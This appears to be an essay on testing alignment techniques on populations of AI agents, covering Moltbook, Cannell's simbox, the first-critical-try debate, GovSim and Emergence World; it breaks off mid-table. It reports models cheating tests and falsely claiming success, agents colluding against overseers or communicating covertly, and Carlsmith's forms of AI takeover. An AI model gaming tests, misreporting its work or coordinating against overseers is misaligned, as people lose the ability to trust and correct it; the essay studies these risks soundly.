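# Testing alignment ideas on populations of AI agents before applying them to advanced AI

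## What it means to use a population of agents as a proving ground

A proving ground for AI alignment is an environment where many AI agents interact and researchers test whether a safety technique works before the stakes are higher. Moltbook, a website where software agents post, comment and vote while humans are supposed only to watch, became a public example in early 2026. Some forum writers saw it as a chance to learn how to keep AI systems within bounds while those systems are still fairly weak. Other researchers prefer closed simulations and games, where they choose the participants and write the rules.

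An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its designers or users intend, within limits they would accept. A purchasing program that finds the lowest price by breaking into a supplier's computers is not aligned, because it pursues the intended goal but ignores those limits.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can act over many steps. At each step, the model produces text, the surrounding software carries out any command in that text (such as opening a file or sending a message), and the result goes back to the model. The underlying model is called the agent's base model. Many agents may share one base model and still behave differently, because their instructions, memories and tools differ.

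A population is a set of agents that can affect one another. Thirty assistants running on unconnected computers are not a population, but they would become one if they read each other's posts, because whatever one wrote would be input for the rest and could change what they did next. The agents on an AI-only social network such as Moltbook are a population that interacts through a public forum.

### How Moltbook works

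Moltbook resembles Reddit, with posts in topic communities ("submolts") and votes that push them up or down. Most of its participants run on OpenClaw, a free program by the developer Peter Steinberger that turns a language model into a personal assistant with access to its owner's files and messaging apps. Owners extend OpenClaw with "skills", bundles of written instructions and optional scripts, and an agent joins Moltbook by installing one. The programmer Simon Willison went through the procedure two days after the launch. The steps below follow his *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), with some later details from *Moltbook* (2026), an analysis of the site by the Brazilian magazine Exame.

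The owner sends the agent a link to an instruction file on Moltbook's server. The agent reads the file, copies it and three companion files to the owner's machine, and registers an account. It receives a secret key that identifies it in later requests, and a link for the owner. The owner uses the link to claim the account by confirming an email address and posting a verification code on X. From then on, the agent reads, posts and votes by sending requests to the site's API.

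OpenClaw brings the agent back for later visits with a "heartbeat", a recurring timer that wakes the agent to go through a task list. Moltbook's instruction file includes an entry for this list: if at least four hours have passed since the last check, download another file from Moltbook, follow it, and record the time. By October 2026 the site's documentation recommended a visit every 30 minutes. On each visit the agent looks through the posts and then posts, comments, votes or does nothing, depending on what its base model produces. Such an action is autonomous if the agent chose it within its standing instructions, without a human prompting that particular action.

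Willison worried that anyone who took over the site could send new instructions to every agent that checked in. An experimenter could use the same feature to reach a large part of the population within hours by editing one file.

Li (2026) explains in *The Moltbook Illusion* that what an agent writes also depends on a personality file, SOUL.md, which sets its tone, interests, boundaries and style of interaction. Moltbook's own instruction file suggests topics, such as something the agent helped its human with that day. The owner can also step in at any time. In *Best Of Moltbook*, an Astral Codex Ten post from the site's first days, Scott Alexander guessed that owners did everything from telling their agents to post whatever they wanted to handing them finished text. How much of the content was autonomous therefore has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the site's format.

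### The site's course in 2026

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. He told NBC News that he built it in his spare time out of curiosity, according to Mediafax's *Moltbook*. He left his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, to run most of the site. Willison's screenshot of 30 January shows 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February.

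The site grew faster than its engineering could handle. In the first days, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that an open database let outsiders post through any account. The database also leaked private data. The site went offline for about 44 hours and its operators reset every key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li gives both 31 January and 1 February as the start of the outage, but only the later date fits 44 hours, since the site came back on 3 February.

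Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) adds that Meta was hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr and did not disclose the price. Meta executive Vishal Shah said that existing users could stay for the time being, according to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*. On 1 October the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, 214,000 of them with a verified human owner. In November, *Quand les réseaux sociaux n’ont même plus besoin de nous* (Charles and Gherman, 2026) still described it as a working platform.

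Moltbook changed considerably after its viral phase. The magazine Exame compared a sample of posts from that phase with posts from June to September and found that the share written by the ten busiest accounts rose from 6% to 52%. Posts with words related to consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, while posts about the engineering of agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. Exame relied on keywords in a sample, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the change is large. Most academic work on Moltbook uses data from its first weeks, and a technique that would have worked on the early population might have little effect on ten accounts that post around the clock.

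### The proposal

Logan Zoellner's *Moltbook and the AI Alignment Problem* (2026) argues for using this moment. It was published on 2 February, while Moltbook was offline, on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk.

Zoellner kept hearing complaints that "bots" had drowned out the "real AI" on Moltbook. Within hours of the site's launch, messages had appeared asking other agents for their keys and some cryptocurrency, and he says scammers soon took over. He finds the complaint odd, since every agent on the site is a program that follows its owner's set-up. Observers had accepted threats against owners, paranoia about surveillance and the invention of a secret language as authentic, but they objected when agents advertised a coin. He argues that people already have expectations about how AI may behave, which permit plotting against humanity but not peddling bitcoin, and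 that Moltbook existed to let agents interact within those expectations.

This leads him to the problem he cares about, how to build a community of AI agents that stays within the bounds people accept. He calls the present "perhaps our first chance to solve it" and is glad the problem has arrived while AI is comparatively weak rather than superintelligent.

Zoellner considers several remedies. Making each owner legally responsible would draw on long-tested law, but it does not scale, because people use agents to save labour and cannot answer for every action. An entry test of intelligence fails because a spammer can use a good model to pass it and then post anything. Checking whether each post is acceptable takes far more resources than producing spam. Zoellner is more hopeful about schemes that put a price on misbehaviour, such as paid identities and, where the stakes are high, compulsory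 insurance.

Zoellner reports no trial of any remedy. His argument is also not quite a proposal for a proving ground yet, because he does not separate two ways that early work on the problem could help. People might gain practice in writing and enforcing rules for agents, which would be useful even if the particular rules later failed. Or they might gain evidence that a particular rule will hold among far more capable agents. Such evidence requires the premise that what restrains weak agents will also restrain strong ones, and Zoellner does not argue for that premise. His closing example is a team of AIs that terraform a planet, a very different setting from a forum, and he grants that someone would still have to solve the ordinary alignment problem for those agents.

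There is a second gap, between staying within accepted bounds and alignment in the usual sense. If an agent fills a forum with coin advertisements because its owner told it to, it does what its owner intends, within limits the owner accepts, but everyone else on the forum objects. On a site with thousands of owners, every agent could serve its owner faithfully and the community could still be unusable. Anyone testing a technique there has to decide beforehand whose acceptance counts.

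Alexander's claim for Moltbook was more modest. He called it the first large-scale experiment in AI society and thought it worth watching for hints of what future agent societies will be like. Watching can reveal problems that nobody had thought of, but testing a remedy requires applying it and comparing what happens with and without it.

### Benchmarks, simulations and deployments

A proving ground is easy to confuse with three better-known activities, partly because the same software can serve for any of them. All four differ in what the person in charge wants to know. Moltbook's simple rule against spam, which limits each account to one post every 30 minutes, can illustrate the difference.

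A benchmark scores one agent on fixed tasks. To test the posting limit, a researcher would put it in the agent's instructions, give the agent a reason to break it (such as a product to advertise by midnight) and count how often the agent complied. The score would be useful to the agent's developer but would reveal little about how much spam the forum would get, which also depends on how many accounts there are and who controls them. The limit allows each agent's account 48 posts a day. Li reports that the security firm Wiz traced the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time to about 17,000 human accounts, or about 88 agents each. An owner with 88 agents could publish more than 4,200 posts a day even if every agent had a perfect score on the benchmark.

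Researchers also use language models to simulate people. A Stanford team did this in 2023 with 25 characters in a small virtual world, and later platforms have scaled the method up to tens of thousands. In a simulation meant to predict human behaviour, the spam limit represents a rule on a human forum. The researcher asks whether members would put up with it, complain or leave, and checks the answer against what real people do. If a simulated member posted every three seconds all night, the researcher would treat that as a defect in the simulation and fix it. In a proving ground, the same behaviour would be a finding, because the agents there represent AI agents rather than people.

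In an ordinary deployment, the operator wants a usable site today. Schlicht said that Clawd Clawderberg deletes spam on its own. An operator in his position can also delete posts, ban accounts and tighten the posting limit in one afternoon without knowing which of these helped. The operator may not enforce the limit consistently, either. Exame found three accounts that posted roughly every three minutes, and one that averaged 410 posts a day, more than eight times the limit. The magazine could not establish whether such accounts had permission or whether the site had stopped applying the limit.

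Someone who uses the population as a proving ground wants to know whether the limit on posts itself reduces spam, how much it hinders other participants, and whether it would still work if the stakes were higher. This requires at least two populations that are alike except for the limit. Some participants need a motive to get around it, because otherwise the trial can't test how well it resists evasion. The experimenter has to measure spam across the whole forum, since spammers who reach the limit may open new accounts or move to the comments. The experimenter then repeats the trial with other base models, including stronger ones, to see whether the result holds.

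Moltbook's worst episode of spam in its first two weeks shows why that design matters. Li found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, 32% of all those in the initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February. Their share then fell to 0.5%, after an intervention by the platform, according to Li's summary. The intervention may have caused the drop, or whoever ran the accounts may simply have stopped. New heavy commenters were already taking their place, including one that produced 8,337 comments in about ten hours. Li's data also include every comment up to 5 February but mainly comments on busy posts after that. Because the four accounts had targeted posts with few upvotes, the later sample may have missed some of their activity. A second copy of the site without the intervention, and a full record of the comments on both, would have made it possible to tell these explanations apart.

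## The argument for testing on weaker agents first

Even a well-controlled trial on Moltbook would leave open whether its result matters for AI systems far more capable than today's agents. *Moltbook and the AI Alignment Problem* does not argue for that step. Spelled out, the case for a proving ground has four premises:

1. Resemblance: populations of present-day agents fail in ways relevantly like the failures people fear from advanced AI.
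2. Cost: researchers can try remedies on these populations at an acceptable cost.
3. Measurement: researchers can measure whether a remedy worked.
4. Transfer: a remedy that works on present agents is evidence about what will work on advanced AI.

The conclusion is that researchers should test remedies on populations of current AI agents first, and use the results to guide what they rely on for advanced AI.

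### What would make each premise false

Failures in weaker agents need to have similar causes to failures in advanced AI, because similar words or actions can have very different causes. *52.5% of Moltbook posts show desire for self-improvement* (2026), a LessWrong post, presents Moltbook as a bridge between small academic experiments and large, messy deployments. It compares 1,000 of the 16,844 posts scraped on 31 January with a list of 48 traits relevant to safety, and treats the share in its title as an early sign of behaviour that could lead to runaway self-improvement. But an agent can write that it would like to be smarter without taking any step to become so, and a model trained on decades of science fiction could write this without having a plan.

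The premise is false for any failure whose cause disappears as agents improve. If an agent gives away a secret key because it can't tell a stranger's message from its owner's instructions, a better base model may fix the problem. But if the agent gives the key away because doing so serves some goal of its own, a better base model may only make it more skilful. The premise is also false if the failures people fear most require abilities that current agents lack.

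How agents behave under pressure is better evidence that they resemble advanced AI than what they post. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, so it does not look like a weakness that will disappear as models improve. However, these figures are for agents working alone, and populations may fail in additional ways.

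The cost premise fails if a realistic trial causes the kind of damage it was meant to prevent, or if it is too expensive or slow for anyone to run before the technique is needed. On Moltbook, the agents' owners pay for the computing, so a large trial is cheap for the experimenter, but the agents have access to real files and accounts. A closed simulation is safer for outsiders, but the experimenter pays for every agent.

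Measurement fails if the score can improve while the problem remains, as when a posting limit pushes spam into the comments. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can reliably agree on the right answer, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Counting advertisements is nearly crisp, while judging whether thousands of agents stayed within limits their owners would accept is fuzzy. On some fuzzy questions people err in the same direction, so adding more judges does not help. Agents may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested.

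A remedy that works only because the agents are weak will not transfer to advanced AI. In Zoellner's insurance scheme, for example, he states that the insurer must be significantly more intelligent than the agent it insures, or the agent will outsmart it and pay too little. A human firm with good software can probably meet that condition for today's forum agents. For the most capable AI in existence, the insurer would have to be smarter still and already aligned, and anyone who had such an insurer would have solved most of the alignment problem. A successful trial on Moltbook would not reveal this difficulty, because the insurer would be smarter than the agents throughout the trial.

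### The simbox

An earlier version of the argument tried to make the premises true by designing a special world for the test. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jake Cannell (2022) proposed raising agents in sealed simulations called "simboxes" (simulation sandboxes). LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Cannell wanted agents that learn what others want, or what would increase others' power to get what they want, and then work towards it. He argued that engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and that an AI with human-level general intelligence is probably more dangerous than either.

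An agent in a simbox starts life knowing nothing of our world. Its own world is pre-industrial and has magic instead of technology, so testers can see how it handles dangerous powers without teaching it that computers exist. It grows up among other agents and must cooperate and compete with them to survive. The designers steer it into situations where its choices greatly affect the others, and panels of human judges score how far it acted as the others would have wished. The agent does not know about the judges and never trains on their scores, so it cannot learn to please them. The judges can also inspect its thoughts. In the hardest test, one agent wins power over its whole world and must choose between keeping that power permanently at everyone else's expense and giving up its own life to revive and empower all the others.

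Cannell planned many such runs, with agents of increasing ability, to learn how altruism changes as a design scales up. The runs test the agent's architecture, meaning the structure and learning rules from which its mind develops. In the forum discussion *Do we have a plan for the first critical try problem*, a sceptic asked what would happen when an agent left the simulation and found that its basic beliefs about reality were wrong. A defender of the plan replied that no trained agent has to leave, because developers would use the architecture that had done well to train new agents in the real world.

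That reply removes one problem, but Cannell also argues that the training environment shapes a mind much more than its architecture does. If he is right, an architecture that produced kind agents in a fantasy village might not produce kind agents when trained on internet data. He would have to answer that the mechanism for caring about others is an exception and works in any environment that contains other minds, but nobody has yet built the agents needed to test this.

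Cannell insists that the agents not know they are being tested, because an agent that suspects a test has a reason other than altruism to behave well. He worries that religion could have a similar effect, since an agent that expects a god to judge it after death might act kindly for the reward, and observers could not easily distinguish this from altruism. He advises against putting an agent into a simbox if it has absorbed much of the internet and knows it may be in a simulation, because such an agent could spoil the test and, if moderately superhuman, might be hard to contain.

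*Blog post review* (2022), on the site Bayesian Investor, finds the proposal promising but expects it to fail by default, because adequate simulations may cost too much. Cannell estimated that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents if they shared most of their memories and skills. The reviewer thought this sharing conflicted with the need to test many different minds. He also asked how many companions an agent needs before its behaviour predicts anything. A small village might be enough to expose many kinds of psychopathy, but not to show how the agent treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. A richer, more realistic world would help with this, but would make containment harder.

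An open network of pretrained models meets almost none of Cannell's conditions. Moltbook's agents run on models trained on internet text, so they have the concepts of computer, simulation and safety test. Information flows both ways, since the agents can access their owners' files and see how others respond to their posts. Their base models finished training before the agents joined, so a trial there tests a finished model together with its instructions and the site's rules, and can show little about how to raise a mind from the start. Nobody can arrange the final choice between power and sacrifice, either.

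In a simbox, the other agents stand in for the humans an advanced AI should care about, while on Moltbook they are just other AI agents. An agent that helped others escape their owners' control would look altruistic by Cannell's measure, but a safety researcher studying Moltbook would hope not to see this.

In exchange, the open network removes much of the reviewer's worry about computing costs and population size. Closed simulations with pretrained models fall in between. They contain the agents and let the experimenter control the setting, but the agents already know about the outside world from their training. Cannell's simplest simbox, a text role-playing game run by a language model, would look much like some of these simulations, except that its players would not have been trained on internet text.

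### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised an objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that applies to all these testbeds. He argues that at some level of capability, an unaligned AI would kill everyone. The first time anyone runs an AI at that level is the "first critical try", because if it goes wrong, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

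Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems before AI becomes dangerous. But he argues that every survivable test happens below the dangerous level of capability, so any alignment it produces must hold across a large change in conditions. Some problems may not appear below that level. An AI can't deceive its developers by looking more aligned than it is until it understands them quite well, and it can't be tempted by an option to overpower them until it has one. Other problems may show up early, go away after a patch, and come back in more capable systems.

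One response is to deliberately produce the later problems early. Yudkowsky says this helps to the extent that researchers foresee all the dangerous problems, manage to create them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work in advanced ones. The second condition is already difficult for a proving ground to meet. A researcher can offer weak agents the chance to seize a simulated town, but an agent that knows the town is simulated does not face the choice the researcher wants to study.

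Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, argues that we can't tell how dangerous a try is just from the fact that it is critical. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to deadly poison, since a drinker who is wrong can't learn from the mistake, but nobody minds because poison is so unlikely. People have also got very hard things, such as the moon landing, right the first time by practising in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to the real one.

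Carlsmith thinks a core part of the worry is that this kind of practice won't work for AI. This is the transfer premise again, which he treats as a separate claim that needs its own defence. The reason for doubt he singles out is that an AI, unlike the moon in NASA's case, might actively work against attempts to learn its motives.

He then ties the timing of a critical try to the first moment when AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. He calls this ability a "decisive strategic advantage" and distinguishes four forms of it.

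| Form | What would make a takeover possible | Carlsmith's view of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could succeed alone | Feasible if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI, and worth working towards |
| Coordination | A set of agents could succeed together and is able to coordinate | Harder, since people may need some AIs to restrain others; limiting communication between them could help |
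| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period without coordinating | Easier than the short-term form, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Three of the four forms involve groups, so experiments on populations can study what tests of single agents can't. Carlsmith calls research on how AIs coordinate neglected. He suggests that preventing coordination could be an important line of defence against systems only somewhat more capable than humans, but is much less hopeful about highly superintelligent ones. Researchers could study today whether agents find hidden ways to communicate, or whether one agent breaking the rules prompts others to follow. Carlsmith describes a similar chain reaction among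 advanced AIs, in which the first to try to seize power changes what the rest stand to gain.

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He argues that people can learn something from experiments on earlier AIs, but not enough, and complains that critics keep responding as if he had said they can learn nothing. His best example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe that NASA launched in 1992. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days in flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, vacuum chambers to test in, and an excellent grasp of the physics,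 which helped the probe get most of the way to Mars but did not prevent the failure.

Yudkowsky thinks the step from testable AI to superintelligence is far larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space. As an analogy, he says that lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they can work out when stealing would be worthwhile. If the plan is for several superintelligent AIs to keep one another in check, the plan as a whole still gets only one try.

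In the discussion under the essay, one commenter quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who responded to *AGI Ruin* by predicting that people will learn a lot from trial and error. The same comment quotes Sam Marks, who thought AIs might try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve. Another commenter says the disagreement is about how much transfers, which the essay cannot settle. A third says the crux is instead how often failed alignment produces an AI that schemes for power. If it mostly produces AIs that game their rewards or generalise clumsily, many failures would be survivable and people could learn from them.

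Yudkowsky's examples show that careful testing can fall short even when good theory supports it. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because he chose them for having failed. Carlsmith's moon landing example has the opposite bias. Another comment describes the gap more usefully by treating a try as "first" to the degree that it differs from all earlier tries combined. On that view, each test with slightly more capable agents or slightly higher stakes makes the next step less new. The ten-dollar comparison suggests a limit, since no safe test includes the moment when a takeover would actually succeed.

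### Finding failures and certifying techniques

A failed trial is more conclusive than a successful one, whatever the size of the gap. Relying on a technique means claiming that it will work in every situation where it is used, and one well-documented counterexample refutes that claim. A posting limit could hold in any number of trials and still have a way around it, but if a group of agents gets around it once, that shows it can be done.

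Showing that a technique rarely fails takes many runs. If it fails in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 clean runs are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, *n* clean runs support an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* on the failure rate, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. Even that rate may be too high. If all of Moltbook's 2.92 million registered agents visited every 30 minutes, they would make about 140 million visits a day, and one failure per million visits would mean about 140 failures a day.

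This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. A thousand agents that share a base model also share its blind spots, so a thousand clean runs may amount to far fewer independent ones. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem in plans to have AI agents do alignment research, and say that human researchers face it too. Studies that use the same models, methods and assumptions tend to be wrong together, so anyone who treats them as independent evidence will be overconfident, even if no single study contains an error.

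The calculation also assumes that later use resembles the trial, which won't be true for advanced AI. Other sciences can tolerate such mistakes because experience eventually corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an overoptimistic safety assessment of a sufficiently capable AI could lead to its release before anyone found the mistake.

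Failures also need careful interpretation. On Moltbook, an owner may have typed the offending message, in which case it isn't evidence about the agent. Even a real failure among weak agents doesn't show that the technique would fail among strong ones. An agent might break a contract because it lost track of the terms, which a more capable agent would remember. Before discarding the technique, researchers have to find out why it failed and whether that cause would persist in stronger agents.

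### If transfer is only partial

The transfer premise can be partly true, and an example with invented numbers shows how the degree of transfer affects what a researcher learns from a trial on weak agents. Suppose the researcher gives a technique a 20% chance of working on advanced AI, and techniques that would work there pass the trial 90% of the time. Techniques that would fail there still pass 80% of the time, because most of the problems that would defeat them do not arise among weak agents. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the researcher's estimate to only 22%, and a failure lowers it to 11%. If techniques that would fail on advanced AI passed only 30% of the time, a pass would raise the estimate to 43% and a failure would lower it to about 3%.

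Yudkowsky and Christiano can be read as disagreeing about what share of the techniques that would fail on advanced AI would still pass tests on weaker agents. Nobody knows this share, and it probably varies by technique. It is likely to be high for limits that work because agents can't open new accounts, and should be lower for rules that hold up against agents with both the means and a strong motive to break them.

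When the share is high, trials still let researchers drop techniques that fail for lasting reasons and spend their effort on the others. Researchers may also find failures that nobody predicted, which helps them meet Yudkowsky's condition that they foresee the dangerous ones.

Another option is to cross the gap in steps. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI helps to produce the safety evidence for the next, in the hope that the difference in capability between generations stays small. Partial transfer may be enough for one small step, but the risk accumulates over many. If a technique has a 95% chance of still working after each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 60% chance of still working after ten. A small step in capability may also bring a large change in what an AI can get away with.

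A technique that has passed a trial on weak agents is still worth using on similar agents, since that doesn't depend on the results transferring to advanced AI. For other agents, partial transfer justifies relying on the technique only where people could notice a failure and recover from it. Carlsmith's proposal to keep any single AI from becoming able to take over would preserve more such situations, and a successful trial on weak agents doesn't justify giving up that protection.

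## Why well-behaved agents can make a badly behaved group

An ambulance comes up behind two self-driving cars. One car learned American rules and moves to the right, the other learned Indian rules and moves to the left, and the ambulance is stuck. Hammond, Chan and colleagues tested this situation with language models in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on each country's rules, gave both copies descriptions of road scenes, and recorded whether they cleared a path. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenarios, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

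Each trained model did what its trainers intended and would probably have passed a driving test in its own country. The blocked road is a collective failure, meaning a bad outcome for the group that nobody could predict by testing each agent alone.

A group can fail in this way even if every agent behaves exactly as it would on its own, because their actions combine badly. An agent may also behave differently around other agents, such as by copying them or retaliating against them. Tests of single agents can miss both problems, but the remedies differ. A shared rule of the road would free the ambulance without making either driver more careful. If an agent picks up bad habits from its neighbours, the remedy is to improve the neighbours or train the agent to behave well despite their influence.

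### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort collective failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but fail to fit their actions together, as with the two cars. Hammond and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. It could persist when agents have no time to communicate or when communicating takes too many resources.

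Conflict happens when agents with different, partly overlapping goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning, since it covers overfishing as well as war. In one example, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. The assistant serves its user well, but if everyone has such an assistant, nobody can get a table. Aligning each assistant better with its user would not help, because the users' own interests conflict.

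Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually in a setting where they rely on competition. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite research that found a 28% rise in margins where two stations competed. Pricing programs can learn that high prices raise profits without any developer intending it. Several AI safety schemes use one AI system to oversee another, and these fail if the two collude against the people in charge. A tester has to decide in advance which cooperation counts as harmful, and *Institutional AI* (2026) lists where to draw that line as an open problem.

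These differences affect the resemblance premise from the previous section. Miscoordination may disappear in stronger agents, but conflict and collusion come from a clash between what the agents pursue and what people want from the group. Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable agents may make the results of such clashes worse. A proving ground therefore gives more useful evidence about advanced AI if its agents have real reasons to compete or collude.

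Some group problems can arise whatever the agents' goals are. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes errors that grow as they spread from one agent to the next, and agents that share private information where it doesn't belong. A mistake that is tolerable in one assistant may be serious if a hundred others act on it.

### Five agents and a lake

A group sharing a fishery can fail even when each agent does only a little wrong. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language models can manage a common resource. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. At the end of each month, the remaining fish double in number, up to that limit. If the agents take 50 tonnes in total from a full lake, the other 50 grow back to 100, so each agent can take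 10 tonnes every month indefinitely.

Suppose each agent takes 11 tonnes instead and nobody adjusts.

| Month | Stock at the start (tonnes) | Joint catch | Fish left | Stock after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The lake is empty in the fourth month. Each agent has caught 39 tonnes, but could have caught 120 over a year at 10 tonnes a month. The lake also empties if only one agent takes 11 tonnes and the other four keep to 10. The stock then falls to 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 tonnes, and runs out in the sixth month. The shortfall more than doubles each time, so the problem looks small for a long time.

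A test of one agent alone on the lake would miss this. A single agent can take 50 tonnes a month from a full lake without shrinking the stock, so one that takes 11 looks very cautious. But whether 11 tonnes is too much depends on how much the other agents take.

In GovSim, the agents choose their catches privately and at the same time. They then see what everyone took and can discuss it in ordinary language before the fish reproduce. A run succeeds if the stock stays at or above 5 tonnes for 12 months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Piatti and colleagues ran 15 language models, all now several generations old, five times in each scenario. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%).

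Most of the measured failures were much cruder than the 11-tonne example. Several of the weaker models caught an average of 20 tonnes per agent over the whole run, a fifth of the lake, because they emptied it in the first month. In tests of a single choice without group discussion, no model chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time. Much of what GovSim recorded was therefore a lack of ability that would also show up in individual tests, and better models may not share it.

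Two other results support this reading. The average run lasted four months longer when each agent's memory included an added sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. Models that were better at working out a sustainable catch from their beliefs about the others also kept the resource going longer. Communication helped too, since agents overused the resource by 22% without it.

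One variation comes closer to a real conflict of interest. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing before a fifth arrived that had been told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three runs out of 15, which could easily be chance. The catch was also shared much less equally. In some runs, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

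### How the company an agent keeps can change it

The fishery can collapse without any agent changing its habits. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) also claim that an agent's alignment itself depends partly on its social surroundings. They argue that developers usually treat alignment as permanent once achieved, even though agents in a group keep adapting to one another.

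Carichon and colleagues give the example of a relief effort after an earthquake. Agents acting for a charity, two governments and a transport company all want to deliver medical aid. The charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents might reach an agreement quickly by giving way to the most powerful party. Together they would deliver the aid but neglect the people in greatest need. The researchers therefore call an agent aligned in a social setting only if its goals fit with the other agents' goals, the balance among users' different values survives, and humanity's well-being is secure.

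Under this definition, an agent could become misaligned because a neighbour changed, even if it went on doing exactly what its user wanted. It is clearer to ask separately whether each agent does what its designers or users intend and whether the group turns out well. Carichon and colleagues also claim that pressure to conform, or to follow a dominant member, can change what an agent does. This claim does not depend on the definition. They base it mainly on research about human groups and call for simulations to test it on AI.

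Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran such a test in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*). They repeatedly paired up agents from groups of 24 to 200 and asked each to pick a name from a list, rewarding the pair if the names matched and penalizing it if they differed. Whole groups settled on one name, even though each agent remembered only a few of its own recent rounds and did not know that it belonged to a larger group.

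Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference for them. Testing an agent's first choice can't detect a preference that appears only after the agent has had some successes and failures with others. When the researchers added agents that always used a rival name, a large enough minority of them could overturn the established convention, though the size needed differed between models. Committed agents could also make a group safer, and some researchers have tried placing agents trained to cooperate among untrained ones. However, it makes no difference to anyone which name wins in this game, so we can't infer from this result how many committed agents it would take to make others do something that their training discourages.

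A small pilot experiment compared one agent with a team more directly. Claude Sonnet 4 controlled robots on a desert island after a plane crash and had to keep ten simulated human survivors alive for up to 30 steps. Three runs used one robot and three used a team of three. Almost 70% of the lone agent's actions involved leading the group or taking over its coordination. The teams left more decisions to the survivors but duplicated work and sometimes disagreed about who was still alive.

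The set-up could have caused these differences. The instructions may have pushed the lone agent towards acting rather than seeking consensus. Each robot on a team also received its own account of events from another language model, and these accounts could contradict each other. With three runs of each arrangement, the experimenters could not tell whether the differences came from working in a group, the design of the experiment, or chance. They also had no settled measure of alignment, so the experiment offers ideas to test rather than evidence that either arrangement is safer.

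### Emergence World

The longest of these experiments ran for 15 days in real time. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) set up five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents. In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on the same base model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town mixed the four models. All five towns had the same roles, starting resources, rules and tools.

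An agent in this world constantly loses energy, has to spend credits to recharge, and dies if its energy reaches zero. It starts with three credits and can win more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also receive credits as a gift or steal them. At the town hall, agents can propose new laws, share out resources or remove a resident. A proposal passes if 70% of the agents support it, so in a town of ten, the proposer needs six others.

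The five towns ended very differently. The crime counts below cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from *Emergence World*, a post by Emergence AI, the company that built the platform. Most of the other figures come from the paper.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
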